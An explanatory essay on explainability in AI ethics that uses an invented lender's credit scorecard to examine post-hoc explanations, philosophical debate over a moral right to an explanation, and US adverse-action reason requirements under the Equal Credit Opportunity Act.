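# Explainability and AI ethics: accountability, trust and the right to an explanation

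## What it means to explain an automated decision

Explainability, in the ethics of artificial intelligence, is the degree to which people can find out and understand why a computer system produced a given result. It matters most for automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, banks to stop payments that look fraudulent, and welfare offices to select claims for investigation. A decision still counts as automated if an employee signs it but does little more than pass on the computer's result. Many people hold that whoever makes such a decision owes an explanation to the person it disadvantages. Others doubt that an explanation would help that person much. The two sides disagree partly because philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists use "explanation" to mean different things.

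### From data to a decision

A lender that automates its decisions starts with features, which are items of information about the applicant, such as income or payment history. A model, here a mathematical rule, turns the features into a score. The score is a number that represents what the lender wants to predict, usually how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender then applies a decision rule, which sets one outcome for scores above a threshold and another for scores below it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, contrasted this procedure in a 2007 report to Congress with older "judgmental" lending, in which a loan officer weighs less standardised information case by case. Scoring uses the same types of information for every borrower. Individual judgement remained the only practical method for a few very large business loans, but it cost too much for most consumer credit.

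An invented lender will serve as the example from here on. It uses this scorecard:

points = 600 + 2 × income in thousands − 1.5 × percentage of available credit used − 40 × missed payments

Approval requires 580 points. One applicant has an income of 30 thousand, uses 60 per cent of the credit available on existing cards and accounts, and has missed one payment.

| Item | Applicant's value | Points |
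|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 600 |
| Income (thousands) | 30 | +60 |
| Available credit used (per cent) | 60 | −90 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −40 |
| Score | | 530 |

The applicant is 50 points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

The lender chooses the threshold of 580, which the formula does not determine. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook for US bank examiners, each bank sets its own cut-off scores to fit its appetite for risk. Suppose a lender earns 100 on every loan that a borrower repays and loses 900 on every default. It breaks even when nine borrowers in ten repay, so it has reason to set the threshold at the score where past borrowers repaid at that rate. A lender that loses less per default can set a lower threshold. At a threshold of 520, the applicant would have received the loan with the same score.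 An explanation of the refusal is therefore incomplete if it covers the score but not the threshold.

Fraud detection works the same way in reverse. The score measures suspicion, and a high score leads the bank or agency to block a payment or open an investigation. An innocent person or honest transaction that the system flags is a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also produces more false positives, so someone again has to choose how much missed fraud and how many false positives to accept.

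### Why some models are opaque

The invented scorecard is an interpretable model because a person can follow it from its inputs to its result. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, described a strict standard under which a person should be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Anyone can do that by hand for the 530. Lipton also described a looser standard, which requires each part of the model to have a plain meaning of its own, as "40 points off for each missed payment" does.

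Simple formulas do not automatically pass either test. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Lipton pointed out that such a model becomes hard to follow once it has enough features, and that a compact neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of many small calculations, may then be easier to read. A linear model's weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, since old people are both more vulnerable and more often vaccinated.

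An opaque model is one whose path from inputs to result people cannot follow. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, is opaque because it is secret. It takes in more than 130 factors, yet Rudin concluded from its documentation that people could interpret it if the company released it. The invented lender could make its own scorecard opaque just by withholding the formula. Companies usually defend such secrecy as a way to protect trade secrets or to stop applicants from gaming the score.

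Complexity is harder to cure, because publication does not help. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, named four mathematical properties that decide how far a person can follow a model in the head, and the scorecard is easy on all of them:

- It is linear. Each extra thousand of income adds 2 points, whatever the applicant earns already.
- It is monotonic, which means that a change in one feature always pushes the score the same way. More missed payments never help.
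- It is continuous. A small change in income or credit use moves the score a little, although the decision itself jumps at 580.
- It has few dimensions: three features, which a reader can hold in mind together.

In machine learning, programmers let an algorithm find the rule in a large set of past cases instead of writing it by hand. The resulting model may use hundreds of features whose effects depend on one another. For example, high credit use might count heavily against a young applicant with two accounts and hardly at all against an older one with five. A lender can have full access to such a model and still be unable to explain in ordinary terms what it does. If the lender also keeps the model secret, outsiders face both secrecy and complexity, and removing one does not remove the other. Even if the code is published, an applicant who cannot read it will learn little from it.

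### What a refused person may want to know

The applicant with 530 points might ask how the system works in general, why it gave this result, or whether the result was justified. A good answer to one of these questions can fail to answer the others. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) observed in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that the people who build a system tend to ask whether it is working as intended, while the person it judges is more likely to ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or to ask what to do differently next time.

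A general description of the system would consist of the formula, the threshold and the data sources. It would be the same for every applicant, and the lender could print it before anyone applied.

An explanation of this particular result has to connect the formula to this applicant's figures, and it can take more than one form. A feature attribution gives each feature a share of the result. Even on a transparent scorecard, the shares depend on what the applicant is compared with. Income added 60 points to the score, but it counts against the applicant in a comparison with a reference applicant who has an income of 50 thousand, credit use of 30 per cent and no missed payments, and who scores 655. Lower income accounts for 40 of the 125 points between them, higher credit use for 45 and the missed payment for 40. US law requires lenders to give something close to a feature attribution when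 they refuse an application, a statement of the principal reasons for the refusal. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the applicant's figures would have changed the decision. With credit use of 26 per cent instead of 60, the applicant would have scored 581, and the lender would have approved the loan.

With an interpretable model, anyone can work out the explanation for a decision from the model itself. An opaque model needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the result without making the model readable. LIME and SHAP are the best-known of these methods. Lipton noted that people do something similar when they give reasons for their choices while the workings of their brains stay hidden. A post-hoc explanation can be plausible but wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produced the result, and correct predictions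 do not guarantee it. Rudin gave the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, but not race. Because all three are correlated in the data, a second model based on race could reproduce most of the first model's predictions, and would then wrongly attribute them to race.

The remaining question, whether the refusal was justified, concerns the reasons that make a decision right or permitted, as distinct from what caused it. The applicant may know every number on the scorecard and still ask why a missed payment should take 40 points off, or why the deduction should be the same after a stay in hospital as after a holiday. Selbst and Barocas argued that people tend to move from description to justification by intuition, accepting a rule because it sounds sensible. Intuition works for missed payments, but it fails if the scorecard also takes 20 points off anyone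 who applies after midnight, because past borrowers who did so repaid less often. Such a rule would be readable and statistically sound, but the applicant would have no idea whether it was fair. Selbst and Barocas wrote that to judge it, one needs to know how and why the developers arrived at the model, which cannot be learned from the model itself.

A 1928 points system for predicting parole violations, which Rudin cites as an early scoring system, added risk points for being a "recent immigrant". Anyone could read the rule, but that did not justify it. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI nevertheless aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. If so, the field mainly explains what caused a decision to people who want to know whether there were good reasons for it.

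### Answering for a decision, changing it and challenging it

Accountability has a narrower meaning in political science than in everyday speech. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition also applies to a private lender. The lender is the actor, and the forum might be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. Publishing the scorecard would make the lender transparent but not accountable, because nobody in particular would have the task of examining it or the power to act on it. The refused applicant is a weak forum, who can ask questions but can seldom do more than go to another lender.

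Definitions of accountability in AI policy are often less demanding. The glossary of *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) quotes an OECD definition that places the onus for a system's proper functioning on the appropriate organisations or individuals. It doesn't specify to whom they must answer.

The applicant's own options are recourse and contestation. Recourse means changing one's circumstances so that a later decision is favourable. Cutting credit use to 26 per cent would be enough, as would raising income to 55 thousand, which would bring the score to exactly 580. The missed payment offers no recourse because the applicant cannot undo it.

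Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong in order to have it reversed. Suppose the missed payment belonged to another customer with a similar name. Correcting the record raises the score to 570, but the lender still refuses because the applicant remains 10 points short. If the lender had also recorded credit use of 60 per cent when the true figure was 50, correcting both errors would raise the score to 585, enough for approval. An applicant can also accept every figure and contest the rule, by arguing that the weights or the threshold are unfair. Both kinds of challenge require a specific claim to dispute. Lipton proposed that a useful explanation should make claims that someone could show to be false, and should offer a way to change the decision if they are. "One missed payment in March" meets that standard, but "insufficient creditworthiness" is too vague to disprove.

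### Explicability in AI ethics codes

Demands for explanation entered AI ethics through the codes of principles that governments, companies and expert groups began to publish in large numbers in the late 2010s. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six of these documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles and a report by a UK House of Lords committee, which contained 47 principles in total. Most of the principles fitted under four headings familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. All six documents also referred in some way to understanding AI systems' decisions and holding someone to account for them, a demand that did not fit under any of the four headings. Their terms for it included "transparency", "intelligibility" and "accountability".

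Floridi and colleagues made this a fifth principle, explicability. It combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). They argued that the other four principles depend on it. Without understanding a system's effects, people cannot tell whether it does good or harm. They cannot sensibly choose to delegate a decision without knowing how the system would act in their place, or hold anyone responsible for a bad outcome without some idea of why it happened. Their recommendations included a framework that would let individuals obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of the decision-making process, especially when things go wrong. They also proposed a separate mechanism for redress that would rely on this framework.

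A decision can meet one half of explicability, intelligibility or accountability, without meeting the other. An applicant may understand the scorecard perfectly but have nobody to complain to, and a bank may answer to a strict regulator for a model that no human can follow. Naming who is responsible is not enough for accountability in Bovens's sense, which also requires a forum with the power to question and judge them. Some codes treat these ideas separately. Australia's AI Ethics Principles, as listed in the survey *Never trust, always verify* (2022), have one item for transparency and explainability, another for contestability and a third for accountability.

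Supporters of explanation expect it to serve four purposes. Explanations should make decision-makers accountable by giving courts, regulators and the public something to examine. They should make decisions fairer by revealing features or weights that should play no part. They should help people act on a decision, by seeking recourse or contesting it. And they should help people trust a system where it deserves trust and withhold trust where it doesn't, which is a different goal from making people trust AI more.

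## The case for and against a moral right to an explanation

An explanation may be useful to a refused applicant even if they have no right to it. A right puts a duty on someone else. If the applicant with 530 points has a moral right to an explanation, the lender must give one even if it would rather not, and it wrongs the applicant by staying silent. This right would not depend on European or US law, because people can have moral rights that no law enforces.

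The argument that later writers most often take up comes from the political philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so a proposed right must protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. The argument has four premises:

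1. People who live under powerful institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque models and opaque bureaucratic rules threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all four are true, people have a right to explanations from the institutions that decide about them.

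### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh's term covers three abilities. Representation is the ability to present one's interests and values to the people who make the rules. Agency is the ability to plan ahead to meet the rules. Accountability, for the person affected, is the ability to make decision-makers correct mistakes and unfairness afterwards. Josef K., the defendant in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, has none of them. Nobody tells him the charge or the rules, so he cannot avoid the offence or answer the accusation.

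Vredenburgh takes a real example from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model that rated teachers so that the city could identify and dismiss the weakest. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

This interest is stronger in some settings than in others. Vredenburgh confines the argument to institutions that give some people authority over others and that those others cannot realistically avoid. Private companies qualify if they distribute something that people need as a matter of justice. A critic may doubt that the invented lender qualifies, because the refused applicant can try another lender. Vredenburgh answers that people who need property to carry out their plans also have a strong interest in credit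 on fair terms. Credit matters even more where incomes are very unequal and poorer people have to borrow to get an education.

An applicant refused by one lender can try another if lenders use different scorecards, but if they all buy the same score, the applicant will have the same 530 at each of them. Vredenburgh accepts that a variety of scoring models would weaken the claim to a personalised explanation from any one lender. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) separately supports the premise about agency, arguing that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions can stop people from shaping their lives according to their own goals.

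### What the lender would have to explain

Vredenburgh asks for two kinds of explanation. A rule-based normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it to the case, which makes it a partial justification. People need this kind to object to a rule or to show that someone misapplied it. A rule-based causal explanation states the rule and what generally causes the result that the rule rewards. People need this kind to plan.

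In a normative explanation, the invented lender might say that it requires 580 points for approval because about nine in ten past borrowers with that score repaid, and that it deducts 40 points for a missed payment because borrowers who had missed payments defaulted more often. A causal explanation would cover what helps people repay loans, such as keeping debts small relative to income. This differs from a counterfactual explanation of the model, such as that credit use of 26 per cent would have been enough for approval.

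Vredenburgh prefers general causes because people can sometimes satisfy a rule without changing what the lender wants to measure. Suppose the applicant owes 1,200 on cards with a combined limit of 2,000, so credit use is 60 per cent. If the card company raises the combined limit to 5,000, credit use falls to 24 per cent and the score rises to 584. The lender would now approve the loan, although the applicant's debts and income have not changed.

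Critics can reply that people need evidence of a wrong more than an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs in the US in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used the result to file a discrimination complaint, although no employer had explained anything. Vredenburgh responds that most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over a credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. To dispute the use of a feature, people need to know why the decision-maker considers it relevant.

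The premise about cost raises a dilemma. An explanation simple enough for the applicant to follow may leave out what mattered, while a detailed and accurate one may be useless without an expert. Tailoring each explanation to its reader would be very expensive for the institution. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules at a high level and that people have free experts and advocates to help them use the description. Indiana took such help away when it tried out automated welfare eligibility. State Senator Vi Simpson complained that people received denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and had no caseworker left to ask which document or signature was missing. An adviser who had handled fifty refusals from the same lender could also spot a pattern that no single applicant would.

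Vredenburgh uses Robodebt, an Australian welfare programme, as evidence that knowing the general rule can be enough. The programme averaged each claimant's yearly income across fortnights and sent a debt notice if the average was too high for the benefits the person had received. Someone who earned 26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners published the method, people could correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their own notice.

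Robodebt used simple arithmetic, however, so publishing it was enough to make it understandable. For a learned model with hundreds of features, Vredenburgh relies on post-hoc methods that build a simpler model with similar results, and concedes that some systems can be described only abstractly and with some inaccuracy. What the right requires depends on the stakes. If a system distributes serious harms or entitlements, the right rules out an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to meet its rules. If it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may do, as long as it puts all competitors in an equally good position. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, so a lender would have to give up a model that nobody could explain in usable terms, even if it predicted repayment better than the scorecard.

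Cordasco and Véliz dispute this part of the argument in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. An explanation that serves self-advocacy must be true and open to independent checking. They argue that, for people as well as AI systems, these demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way. A general right to detailed explanations would then make decisions worse. They accept that legality, fairness or trust can still require a detailed explanation. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right itself on trust. The objection has little force against the scorecard, because the lender fixed its criteria in advance and anyone can check the 530 by hand. It has more force against a learned model, whose criteria come from the data.

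### Explanations for the public

A defender of explanation can also start from the decision-maker's power instead of the applicant's interests, as the philosopher Seth Lazar does in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. Good results are usually not enough to make power morally acceptable. Those who hold it must also keep to limits and proper procedures (what Lazar calls procedural legitimacy) and have the right to exercise it (proper authority). Both depend on publicity, which means that members of the community must be able to find out whether the powerful meet these standards.

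One of Lazar's examples is a town that wants 1,000 special constables to deal with litter. A computer system picks them at random, notifies them directly and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, nobody can tell whether the constable is real or an impostor, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority. Lazar also argues that secrecy undermines equality, because people who cannot tell whether the powerful treat them as equals do not have an equal relationship with them. This argument would apply even to a lender that treated every applicant impeccably, if it did so in secret.

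Lazar concludes that decision-makers owe explanations partly to the people they decide about but mainly to the political community. They must be able to explain the system on demand, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they don't have to explain every decision as it happens. A full explanation would cover the rules the system applies, the data behind it, and who made the choices and with what authority. It would show whether the system treats like cases alike, which an examiner can test by changing an applicant's race and holding the relevant features constant. It would also show whether a small change in the data, or a different but equally good model, would have reversed the result.

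The comparison with other models could matter greatly to the applicant. Another scorecard with the same threshold might predict repayment equally well but deduct only 0.5 points for each percentage point of credit use. The applicant would score 590 on it and get the loan. The refusal would then depend on an arbitrary choice between two models, and the applicant could not learn this from a list of the principal reasons.

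The lender could meet much of Lazar's demand by opening its records to a regulator and sending the applicant nothing. Lazar sees this as an advantage when openness would let people game the system, because the community's representatives can inspect it in private. But private inspection does little for an applicant whose file contains someone else's missed payment. Procedural legitimacy, as Lazar describes it, includes a chance to see the evidence and reasons for an adverse decision and to mount a defence, but these standards may not apply to a private lender. Governments exercise power in the community's name, and Lazar holds online platforms to much the same standards when they enforce copyright law on the community's behalf. An ordinary company exercises power only with the community's permission, which it must be able to show it has. Lazar's argument is therefore stronger against a welfare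 office than against the lender.

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, finds both Vredenburgh's and Lazar's reasons compelling but warns that an explanation can increase the power of whoever gives it. An applicant who learns that credit use of 26 per cent would have been enough knows how to get the loan, but has to take the advice on trust. The lender could equally have named an income of 55 thousand, and its choice between the two influences what the applicant does next. Pamuk is mainly concerned with governments. If a child protection agency used an algorithm to work out what parents must do to keep their children, the parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice was intrusive or puzzling. Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems to the public, in plain language and by standards people have settled through politics. For a lender, that would mean defending the weights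 and the threshold, which a counterfactual explanation does not justify.

### Consideration for the person

The arguments so far concern what people can find out, but Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, look at how the decision-maker reaches the decision. They argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. These duties are both epistemic (concerning knowledge and belief) and practical. They argue that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and that a violation counts heavily against using an opaque system.

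An epistemic duty for the lender might be to judge the applicant on evidence that it has reason to think relevant, and a practical duty might be to give the applicant's interests proper weight. Staff who use the scorecard can check whether they are meeting these duties, because they can see which three features decide the matter and ask whether a payment missed during a hospital stay deserves a deduction of 40 points. If they use a model that they cannot follow, they do not know what they are holding against the applicant, and a letter of explanation sent afterwards would not correct this. This approach could therefore explain why opacity is wrong even when an applicant has no use for an explanation, for example because nothing would change the result.

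The lender might answer that it shows consideration by using the most accurate model available, since a less accurate one refuses more people who would have repaid. But accuracy is an average over many borrowers, and a model can be accurate on average without accounting for one borrower's unusual circumstances. The same objection applies to the scorecard, which everyone can read but which also leaves out the hospital stay. If lenders owe applicants consideration, transparency helps them provide it but does not guarantee that they will.

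### Whether anyone can supply the reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, grants that explanations would help people to judge whether decisions are fair, to protect their autonomy and to assess wider social harm, but objects that explanations good enough for these purposes may not be available. Naming factors that made a difference to an event explains it at least in part, but which factors are worth naming depends on what the person asking wants to know. In Taylor's example, a lender turns down a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long loan history. That reason is enough for someone who wants to know what to change, but someone who wants to know whether the refusal was fair must also ask why loan history matters. It could be a sign of responsible borrowing, or count only because it goes with being well off.

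Credit use on the invented scorecard is ambiguous in the same way. High use may mean that someone has borrowed too much or only that card companies gave them a low limit, and the scorecard deducts 1.5 points per percentage point in both cases.

Taylor sees three difficulties with a right to an explanation. Engineers may be unable to identify which factors made a difference in a complex model. The model also has no reasons for treating a factor as relevant, and Taylor compares asking it for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. If the organisation behind the model has to supply the reasons, it will face far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers did. Nobody can have a right to something that does not exist, and a right that would transform banking, medicine and government needs a very strong case.

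Defenders have a good reply about reasons. Vredenburgh places the duty on the lender, whose staff chose what to predict, which features to collect and where to set the threshold, and can explain those choices. Taylor acknowledges that a system may reflect the reasons of the organisation that uses it, but points out that organisations usually keep those reasons hidden. A right to explanation would change that, and Taylor agrees that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if the company became more open.

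The objection is stronger when an algorithm found the rule. If applicants lose points for applying after midnight, the lender's only reason is a correlation with past repayment. A better method of explanation would not settle whether a correlation alone is an acceptable reason to refuse someone, because that is a moral question.

### Judging systems by their outcomes

Taylor recommends judging opaque systems by their outcomes. If automated decisions consistently favour the rich or hold back social mobility, that is enough reason to act, whatever goes on inside the system. Taylor compares this approach with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

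An outcome audit of the invented lender would compare approval rates between groups. US regulators use a similar rule of thumb in employment, suspecting discrimination if an employer selects members of a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. If the lender approved 60 per cent of one group's applicants and 42 per cent of another's, the ratio would be 70 per cent, and an auditor would have grounds to investigate without examining the model. In employment, though, such a pattern obliges the employer to justify its practice. Vredenburgh cites the procedure as an example of a duty to explain that begins when there is evidence of unfairness, and on that reading an outcome audit is a way of deciding who owes an explanation.

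An audit would probably miss a refusal based on an error in the applicant's file, such as another customer's missed payment recorded there by mistake, because one wrongful refusal among thousands would barely change the approval rate. An audit also would not help the applicant plan. Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve fairness and autonomy.

A more radical view is that only accuracy matters. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments without understanding why they work, and that preferring explainable systems to accurate ones could harm patients. Lazar replies that medicine has advantages many automated decisions lack. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. A lender, by contrast, finds out whether the people it approves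 repay, but not whether those it refuses would have done so. It also doesn't want the same thing as the applicant, since it may profit from turning away someone who needs the money.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues for explanations from these critics' own premise that outcomes are what matters. The outcomes depend on the decisions people make with a system, and an accurate system does not always improve them. Buijsman cites an experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those helped by an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time got 53.9 per cent of the answers right, against 55.5 per cent for those without it. When the system's answer differed from their own first answer, they kept their own 72 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that people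 can also rely on a system too much. Among 181 professional recruiters, those with a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse and put in less effort than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate.

Buijsman argues that explanations would help people see when a system is right. But in most of the experiments Buijsman reviews, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations made little or no difference to people's decisions. Buijsman responds that these explanations did not help people understand the system either, so the experiments reveal little about what real understanding would do. In a few studies, people relied on wrong answers less often when researchers designed explanations to make the system's answers easier to check. These results are a good reason to develop better explanations, but a weaker reason to make lenders provide the kinds that have mostly failed.

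The invented lender also has no employee reviewing the score before a refusal, so nobody can rely on the model too much or too little. Buijsman's other argument, that decision-making improves over time if people can get mistakes corrected, applies more directly. An applicant who sees the data can dispute a wrong figure, but can't dispute the model's reasoning without knowing what it was. If nobody can challenge that reasoning, the same mistake may affect applicants for years, even if the model was initially more accurate than its predecessor.

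### Whether the cases are too rare

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that such benefits establish a right. They consider several versions: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right grounded in public reason (roughly, the idea that citizens are owed justifications they can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision system. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to get what its supporters want. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they consider these cases too rare and scattered to ground something as weighty as a right.

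Errors in a loan applicant's file seem to support the case against a right to an explanation. The applicant can spot a wrong figure and ask the lender to correct it without knowing the scoring formula, so a right to see and correct one's data would be enough. That right would help less if the file held 300 items, because the applicant would not know which were worth disputing. And an applicant who accepts every figure but thinks 40 points is too much to deduct for a missed payment cannot make that objection without knowing the rule that deducts them.

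How much rarity matters depends on the cost of explaining. Suppose the lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, and one refusal in 500 contains a mistake that only an explanation would reveal. The lender would have to send 100,000 explanations to help 200 people, because neither it nor the applicants know which refusals contain mistakes. With the scorecard, a computer can produce the explanations for next to nothing. If each one took an hour of an employee's time, Karlan and Kugelberg would have a much stronger case.

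Buijsman's article contains a reply to the idea that other safeguards could replace individual explanations, though it does not discuss Karlan and Kugelberg. Information about a system's aims, performance and biases lets people object to the system as a whole. But a system can be acceptable overall and still make mistakes about individuals, who will find it hard to challenge those mistakes without knowing the reasoning in their own case. This suggests that the usual statistics would be a poor way to find out whether such mistakes are common, but it does not show that they are.

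Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar policies in social and natural science. Governments base many rules on statistical models that few citizens could follow. Vredenburgh's discussion of US rule-making offers a partial answer. When a federal agency proposes a rule, it first publishes a notice giving its reasons, the need for the rule and the source of its authority, so that the public can comment. Vredenburgh's argument also extends beyond algorithms to any institution whose fairness and legitimacy depend on informed self-advocacy, including an opaque bureaucracy that uses only paper records.

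### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, accepts that some decisions need explaining but objects to a principle that all AI should be explicable. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, whatever kind of system made it. A refusal of credit needs an explanation whether a clerk or a neural network produced it. If the same lender uses a neural network to sort its incoming post, nobody needs an explanation, and a general principle would only hinder a harmless use.

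The catch in Robbins's title is that an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable. To object to the midnight rule, the applicant must already believe that the hour should not count. But if the lender knows which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, it can program them by hand and does not need machine learning. The scorecard fits this argument well because its three features are easy to defend. Other lenders, though, may know which features are acceptable but not how much each should count. A lender willing to use income and missed payments, but not race, could still need past data to decide whether a missed payment should lower the score by 40 points or 20. An explanation would then let an outsider check that the model used no unacceptable features.

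Buijsman also holds that the decision is what people need to be able to explain, and describes ways of using opaque models that allow this. For example, one health insurer uses a model to pay out claims that score high enough, while employees assess the rest without the model's help, so a person can explain every rejection. If the invented lender did the same, a loan officer would assess the applicant with 530 points, and the officer's reasons would be the explanation. Nobody would have to explain the approvals, since applicants do not contest them.

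A lender would find the arrangement harder to adopt than Buijsman's insurer would, because individual judgement is expensive in consumer credit. The officer would also know that the application had not been approved automatically, and might look for reasons to refuse it. The explanation would then leave out part of what led to the refusal.

### The double standard

Passing refusals to a loan officer makes them easier to explain only if officers can give better explanations than models can. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues questioned whether they can. People often do not know why they made a decision and come up with plausible reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues worried that regulators would hold algorithms to a standard that no human meets, and proposed that explanations of algorithms should resemble those that people give one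 another, which refer to aims and reasons and leave out the underlying mechanism.

The scorecard example supports them in one respect. A loan officer who thought the applicant "seemed a poor risk" may have been reacting to an accent without realising it, whereas the lender can explain each of the 530 points. If only machines had to be transparent, the lender could avoid the requirement by going back to loan officers, who explain less.

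Lazar replies that human decision-makers in institutions are less opaque than this suggests. A bank officer needs no special insight into their own mind to report what procedure the bank followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar applicants alike and who had the authority to decide. An organisation that uses a model can answer the same questions. Human and automated decisions can therefore meet the same standard, although this leaves open how much more an organisation should disclose about the model itself.

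Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), defended holding algorithms to a stricter standard than people. Vredenburgh's argument supports this view. Explanations take fewer resources to produce for algorithms than for human decisions, so the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict. Lazar's account of power also supports it, because computational systems allow fewer people to affect more lives. A loan officer who is too hard on missed payments harms the customers of one branch. But if the lender's algorithm deducts 40 points for a missed payment when the evidence supports only 20, every applicant with one missed payment and a score between 560 and 579 loses a loan they should have had.

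## Credit refusals in the United States: the duty to give reasons and the Apple Card complaints

American lenders have owed refused applicants an explanation since March 1977. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and gave applicants the right to know why they were refused. The right applies whether a loan officer or a scoring system made the decision. Supporters of this right expected it to discourage discrimination, so American lending is a good place to test whether explanations make decisions fairer.

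### The right to specific reasons

The right to reasons appears in title 15 of the U.S. Code, under *Scope of prohibition*. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it takes "adverse action", it must also give the applicant a statement of reasons. Adverse action includes refusing credit, revoking it, or declining to lend substantially the amount requested. The lender may send its reasons at once, or it may tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them and then answer within 30 days of a request. The statement must contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give their reasons orally.

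The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under them, as the CFPB text sets out, the refusal letter must also name the federal agency that supervises the lender's compliance, which gives the applicant somewhere to complain. The Federal Reserve publishes the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in which the bureau interprets the rules. It contains four main points about reasons:

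- The lender must disclose the principal reasons. The rules set no number, but the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.
- The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.
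- The lender must name a factor even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The bureau's example is "age of automobile".

A lawful letter to the applicant with 530 points could therefore list missed payments, use of available credit and income. The Act does not require the lender to disclose the threshold of 580 or how many points the applicant lost for each item. If the lender also took off 20 points for applying after midnight, and this was a principal reason for the refusal, the letter would have to include something like "time of application". The applicant would then know about the rule, but the lender would not have to justify it. Vredenburgh's normative explanation goes further because it includes the reasons for a rule.

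The commentary also covers lenders that combine scores with human judgement. If the score alone leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is inconclusive and an officer then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both stages. This partly answers the worry that a loan officer's explanation would leave out the computer's part in the refusal.

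The right to reasons has limits. For example, a shop's refusal of a credit card is not adverse action if the circumstances suggest fraud, so the Act does not entitle the cardholder to reasons.

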